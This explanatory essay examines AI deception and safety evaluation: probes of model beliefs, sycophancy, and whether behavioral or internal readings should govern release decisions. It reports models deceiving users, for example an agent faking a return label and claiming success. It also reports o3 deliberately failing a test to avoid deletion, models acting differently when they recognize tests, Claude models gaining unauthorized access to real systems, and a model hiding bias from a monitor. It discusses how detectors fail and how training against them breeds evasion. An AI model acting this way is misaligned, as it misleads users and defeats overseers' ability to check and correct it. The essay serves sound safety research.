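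*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model that answers allies truthfully and rivals falsely. In conversations with allies, the labels "true" and "what the model is about to say" are identical. A probe trained only on those conversations failed on conversations with rivals, but a probe trained on both kinds recovered the truth perfectly. Small amounts of steering along the second probe's direction had no consistent effect, so its perfect decoding didn't show that the model used the decoded information.

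The state is coherent if it respects logic and survives rephrasing. If a model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France. Researchers can test this without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model that believes it is even should disbelieve that it is odd. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' measured beliefs were rarely exactly coherent, but most needed only modest adjustments to become so.

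Uniformity means that the same method of reading the state works across topics. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against it from Marks and Tegmark, who found different truth directions for statements about cities and for the negations of those statements.

Use means that an internal state guides the model's output as a belief would. For example, if a model advises taking an umbrella in the rain, pushing its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" toward false should make the advice worse. The test is hard to generalize because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do, and a deceiver needs true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does.

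By these standards, the probe for geometric relations has not yet passed the test of use. The signal in the agent study seems to influence behavior, but it can't count as a belief because it predicts what the agent will do rather than whether some claim is true.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel identifies belief with a set of dispositions rather than an inner state. On his view, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to avoid wearing them, to recoil at the sight of them, and so on. An alien with the same dispositions would have the same belief, even if its insides were entirely different. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes an estimate that most philosophers of mind probably disagree and take belief to be a matter of inner representation.

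The dispositions in Schwitzgebel's account of belief include conscious experiences, which may not apply to language models. He therefore suggests the term "belief*" for the same pattern of dispositions without consciousness. A model believes* a claim if it consistently outputs the claim when asked about it and often relies on it when answering other questions where it is relevant.

### From a gap to a lie

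The two views can lead to different conclusions about the same gap. In the example from *Inside-Out*, Gemma 2 9B usually names BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58 bus, while a probe ranks Volvo first. For Herrmann and Levinstein, the model may believe that Volvo makes the bus if the state the probe reads is also coherent, uniform and used. For Schwitzgebel, belief* depends on how the model answers rephrased questions and draws inferences. If it treats BMW as the maker everywhere, it doesn't believe* that Volvo is, regardless of the probe's ranking. An answer that appears only after steering or fine-tuning wouldn't count either, because it reflects a disposition of the altered model.

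The views should disagree less often about larger models. As models grow, the accuracy of their answers tends to catch up with that of probes, and Smolin and Wilder found that a single degree of belief predicts the responses of more capable models better than those of less capable ones.

On either view, lying requires more than a mismatch between internal and behavioral measures. On the usual definition, a liar asserts something they believe to be false in order to make someone else believe it. The mismatch is at most evidence about what the model believes, and that belief may have changed by the time the model answers.

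*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) shows how internal and behavioral measures can diverge in reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model could usually answer the science questions correctly without pressure from a user. In one conversation, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami suggested a wrong answer about tectonic plates. The model at first favored the right answer, with a log probability ratio of +5.4. At the fifth sentence of its reasoning, which mentioned the village, the ratio fell to −2.4. In all four models, agreement with the user built up during the reasoning rather than being fixed by the prompt. A probe reading taken before the reasoning would disagree with the final answer, but this may be because the reasoning itself led the model to the error.

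In *The Hypocrisy Gap*, Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026) turn this kind of mismatch into a score. They project activations onto a truth direction, once when the model judges a claim neutrally and once while it explains its answer to an insistent user, and subtract the second projection from the first. The score detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.73 across three models. Shiromani and colleagues call the neutral projection an "internal belief" but warn against taking it as belief in the philosophical sense.

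To support the claim that a model is lying, researchers would have to show that it still represents the truth as it answers and that its false statements depend on what it gains from them. For the agents with missing files, they could vary whether claiming success is rewarded while keeping the task and the missing file the same. If the agents invented files just as often without the reward, then withholding the truth to get it would be a poor explanation of their behavior.

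## Which reading should govern a safety judgment?

No single kind of measure should decide every safety question. Harmful behavior is reason enough to hold a model back, whatever its activations look like. Good behavior is weaker evidence when the model may have recognized the tests, and internal measures add the most in that case. An alarming internal reading should usually be investigated before anyone reaches a verdict, because detectors raise many false alarms and researchers have few confirmed cases of deception to test the detectors on.

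There are four main positions: the behavioral reading should govern, the internal reading should, the more alarming of the two should, and neither should until someone has explained why they disagree.

### The case for behavior

Models do harm through their outputs. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that handle email, shopping and payments in simulated apps. In one task, the agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label's file was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

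Zhang and colleagues compare each report with a log of what the agent had seen and done by that point. They call a report deceptive if it materially misleads the user, regardless of intent, excluding failures that the agent admits. The share of deceptive runs ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The friend with a useless label has the same problem whether or not the agent's activations represented the report as false.

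Behavioral tests can also rule out ignorance as the cause of a false answer. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), researchers first ask a model in neutral terms whether a customer is owed, for example, a refund to their card. They then give the model a business reason to deny the refund, and score it for lying only if it answered the neutral question correctly.

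Real incidents can change a safety judgment without any deception detector. By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. In some of these incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

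The weakness of this position is that evaluators mostly see behavior in tests and have to infer behavior elsewhere. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Tests that o3 recognizes will therefore understate how often it acts covertly elsewhere.

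A defender of behavioral testing can reply that this experiment measured behavior too. A simpler version needs no access to the model's reasoning. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude models often cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The results are tentative, and the one for Fable 5.1 is ambiguous. That model may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may have suspected a test even without the added line. Its activations might help distinguish these explanations.

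A more cautious version of the position bases the safety judgment on what a model can't do rather than what it chooses to do. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* describes this as the usual approach in AI control, the study of how to use models safely without trusting them. But the result of a capability test also depends on whether the model tries. *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test that included a hidden note warning that high-scoring models would be deleted. o3 worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test.

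### The case for internal readings

Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception, argues that evaluators without access to a model's internals must assume that the model always recognizes tests and that this recognition affects every result. It wants outside evaluators to have access to the model's activations, its unedited reasoning, and a way to suppress its internal representation of being tested. It also argues that training can suppress outputs more easily than activations.

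The research organization FAR.AI adds, in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, that a text monitor has no access to knowledge that a model holds but doesn't express. The monitor must also be capable enough to supervise the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that monitoring outputs may work less well as models improve, because they do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

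Intervening on a model's internals can also change a behavioral result. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, subtracting a test-awareness direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations raised its misalignment score from 0% to 8%. Unless the subtraction simply disrupted the model, the original score understated its misalignment. Even here, the evidence of a problem came from the model's behavior after the intervention.

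The main objection is that internal readings can't replace behavior as evidence if they depend on behavior for their meaning. Researchers train and check probes on labeled examples, and the labels come from what a model wrote or what someone told it to do.

### Why deception detectors are hard to validate

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the labeled examples they need to evaluate deception detectors. These detectors are meant to catch strategic deception, which is systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To confidently label an example as strategic deception, researchers need to know what the model believes and wants.

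Some deception is closer to a reflex. A dog that whines at the door may mislead its owner into thinking it needs the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. Smith and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a model trained to assess loan applications. It was rewarded for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavored applicants more critically. It could have been planning to fool the monitor or just have picked up a habit of doing this. One way to find out would be to change what the model believes about the monitor and see whether its summaries change.

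Roleplay also makes probe results ambiguous. One prompt from the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether classified documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it snapped to attention, then gave the president its word that the documents were secure. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. If a probe doesn't flag the answer to the president, it may have missed a lie, or it may be correct because the model was only playing a role.

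A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, a researcher who labeled Gemini's answers as lies would mark an accurate probe as wrong.

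The obvious remedies have similar problems. The label is usually clear when a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive, but a probe could then succeed by detecting words about deception, and it might not work on a model that leaves them out. Researchers can also train a model to lie on cue, but this may teach it only an automatic response. They could try to detect statements the model knows are false, instead of deception, but they would still have to establish what the model believes.

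Smith and colleagues point out that many of these problems apply equally to behavioral lie detectors, such as follow-up questions, so their argument doesn't favor behavioral measures for detecting deception. It does favor them for assessing harm, because a judge can label a report misleading without determining what the model believed.

### Training against a detector

A working detector can stop being good evidence once developers train against it. Cundy and Gleave found that such training can produce models that evade the detector, although FAR.AI hopes that robust detectors will help produce aligned models as well as find misaligned ones.

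Bayes' rule shows what happens to the evidence:

odds of deception after a clean reading = prior odds × P(clean | deceptive) / P(clean | honest)

Suppose that one model in ten is deceptive, and that a detector gives a clean reading for 99% of honest models and 20% of deceptive ones. A clean reading then lowers the probability of deception from 10% to 2.2%. If training against the detector raises the share of deceptive models with clean readings to 95%, a clean reading lowers the probability only to 9.6%. The training may also have made deception rarer, but a clean reading can't show this.

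Developers can keep one detector out of training and use it only for the final check. This check becomes less reliable if they retrain the model every time it fails, because they are then selecting for models that pass. Apollo Research's argument about suppression has a similar limit, since activations are unlikely to stay harder to suppress than outputs if developers train against them.

### The case for the more alarming reading

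If releasing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, holding back is the better choice whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. A single alarming reading could be enough to raise the probability above that level.

Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 became a test of this view. According to a summary that Apollo co-wrote for Anthropic, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often said that it was being tested. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It gave no formal assessment and said that its testing should not count as evidence either way. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* argues that this outcome should have been "a flashing alarm", and that Anthropic treated it as a footnote.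 The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a milder form of the same idea, requiring developers to leave safety margins for uncertainty in their risk assessments.

Under this rule, anyone who takes enough readings will eventually find an alarming one, even if the model is safe. With ten independent readings and a 5% false-positive rate for each, a safe model has about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The rule also gives developers an incentive to take fewer readings.

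AgentDecept shows how false alarms can outnumber real ones even when a detector has a high AUROC. Zhang and colleagues fed transcripts of Gemini agents to a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The probes measure how GLM processes a transcript, not the internal state of the agent that wrote it. The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs, or 18.9%.

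Suppose that one case in 1,000 is deceptive, and treat the 1% for now as the share of honest cases that the probe flags:

| | Cases | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 18.9 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 18.9 of the 1,017.9 flags are right, or 1.9%. In the study's data, where 11% of the runs were deceptive, about seven in ten flags would be right at the same rates. Allowing 5% false positives would catch all the deceptive cases, as it did in the study, but only 2.0% of the flags would be right, and reviewers would have five times as many to check.

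The study counts detections per run but false alarms per turn, so the 1% is not the share of honest runs the probe would flag. Runs average 16 turns, and one false alarm is enough to flag a run. If the errors were independent across turns, the probe would flag 1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15% of honest runs, and about one flag in 790 would be right.

The AUROC rules out a result that bad if it uses the same run scores as the threshold. Every honest run above the threshold outranks the 81.1% of deceptive runs below it, and an AUROC of 0.979 means only 2.1% of pairs of honest and deceptive runs are in the wrong order. The probe can therefore flag at most 0.021 / 0.811 ≈ 2.6% of honest runs, so at least one flag in about 140 is right.

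Such a probe is still useful for deciding which transcripts to read. With the rates in the table, reviewing the 1,018 flagged cases would uncover about 19 deceptions, compared with about one in the same number of cases chosen at random. But the number of flags would not reliably show whether a model deceives. A model that never deceived would produce about 1,000 flags, only 18 fewer, and that difference is smaller than the chance variation in the count (a standard deviation of about 31).

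### The case for explaining the disagreement first

Apollo's decision not to assess Opus 4.6 comes closest to the fourth position, although in that case the model's good behavior conflicted with its own statements about being tested. The argument for the fourth position is that disagreements with different causes need different remedies.

Anthropic found an example in the same model, Opus 4.6. A tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. Its activations showed features related to deception, so Anthropic traced how it had produced the number. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and it reported that answer instead of the tool's. The false report didn't come from a plan to deceive, but after writing 491, the model represented its answer as misleading. Treating the deception-related features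 as proof of a hidden goal would have been a mistake, but so would dismissing them, since the user still received a false report.

The practical objection is that an explanation may come too late or not at all. Apollo received its first version of Opus 4.6 on January 24, and Anthropic published the system card in February. Someone has to decide whether to release a model while an alarm remains unexplained. Releasing it by default means the alarm has no effect on the decision, but waiting by default blocks the model indefinitely if nobody can explain the alarm.

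### What each combination supports

Which reading should govern by default depends on the question. A model's behavior is enough to establish whether it has caused harm. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task is capable of it, but one that fails may have held back. It is harder to tell whether a model would behave equally well outside a test, and evaluators need to vary or suppress its awareness of the test to find out. Judging whether a model is lying requires evidence about both its beliefs and its statements.

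The table assumes that the evaluators have checked their tests and detectors for the artifacts that can produce a false disagreement:

| Behavior and internals | Release | Further testing | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, clean | Supported, within the range of the tests | Confirm that the detector catches known cases in this model | Check random samples of outputs as well as flagged ones |
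| Good, alarming | Delay or limit it while investigating | Trace the cause; repeat tests with test awareness suppressed | Have people review internal flags |
| Bad, clean | Block it if the harm is serious | Look for carelessness or confusion; check what the detector misses | Monitor outputs and restrict what the model can do |
| Bad, alarming | Strongest case for blocking it | Find out how widespread the problem is and what caused it | If the model is already in use, restrict it and monitor both |

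Bad behavior should not be excused because internal measures show no problem. An agent that damages a system through carelessness may show no internal sign of deception, which only suggests where to look for the cause. The hardest case to judge is a model that behaves well but has alarming internal measures. Anthropic described something close to this in Claude Opus 4.8, which improved on most alignment measures but also gave "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness".

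A trend with scale affects the forecast for the next model more than the judgment of the current one. If both readings are good but the detector catches fewer known lies as models grow, a clean reading on the next model will be weaker evidence of honesty. If behavior improves while internal signs of test recognition increase, the next model's scores will probably be better but less informative about safety, so evaluators should prepare less recognizable tests in advance. If bad behavior becomes rarer while the internal readings stay clean, the next model may be safer, but the detector will still miss the bad behavior that remains. If both readings worsen, developers have a reason to delay the next model as well as the current one.

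These forecasts are usually rough. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports how often Anthropic's internal tools, in its audits, linked a model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made: 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. A straight line through the four, treated as equally spaced, predicts 45% for the next model, with a 95% prediction interval from 32% to 58%. The four models also come from different product lines. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changes behavior, or in which direction. Without that information, even a precise forecast of awareness wouldn't predict how the next model will behave.

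### Current practice

Developers and evaluators mostly rely on behavior and use internal readings to investigate or qualify it. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had recently put significant effort into investigating incidents of unwanted behavior. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

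One of the company's tools, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), translates activations into text. One model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so when the tool suggested that Opus 4.6 privately believed it was being tested, the researchers checked the finding with independent methods.

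The UK AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator, qualified its behavioral results in a similar way. It found no sabotage by Opus 4.6, but warned in its summary for Anthropic that the model might behave differently when it had a real opportunity to sabotage research, or might do so too rarely for the tests to catch.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes the same difficulty across the field. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* summarizes the report's finding that some models can tell evaluation from deployment and change their behavior accordingly. *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* quotes the report's conclusion that reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct".

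Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines the alignment assessment with experience of earlier models, an analysis of how training could have produced hidden misalignment, and safeguards that should limit the damage if the assessment is wrong. Its safety case doesn't rest on either internal or behavioral readings alone. The report lists several limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.
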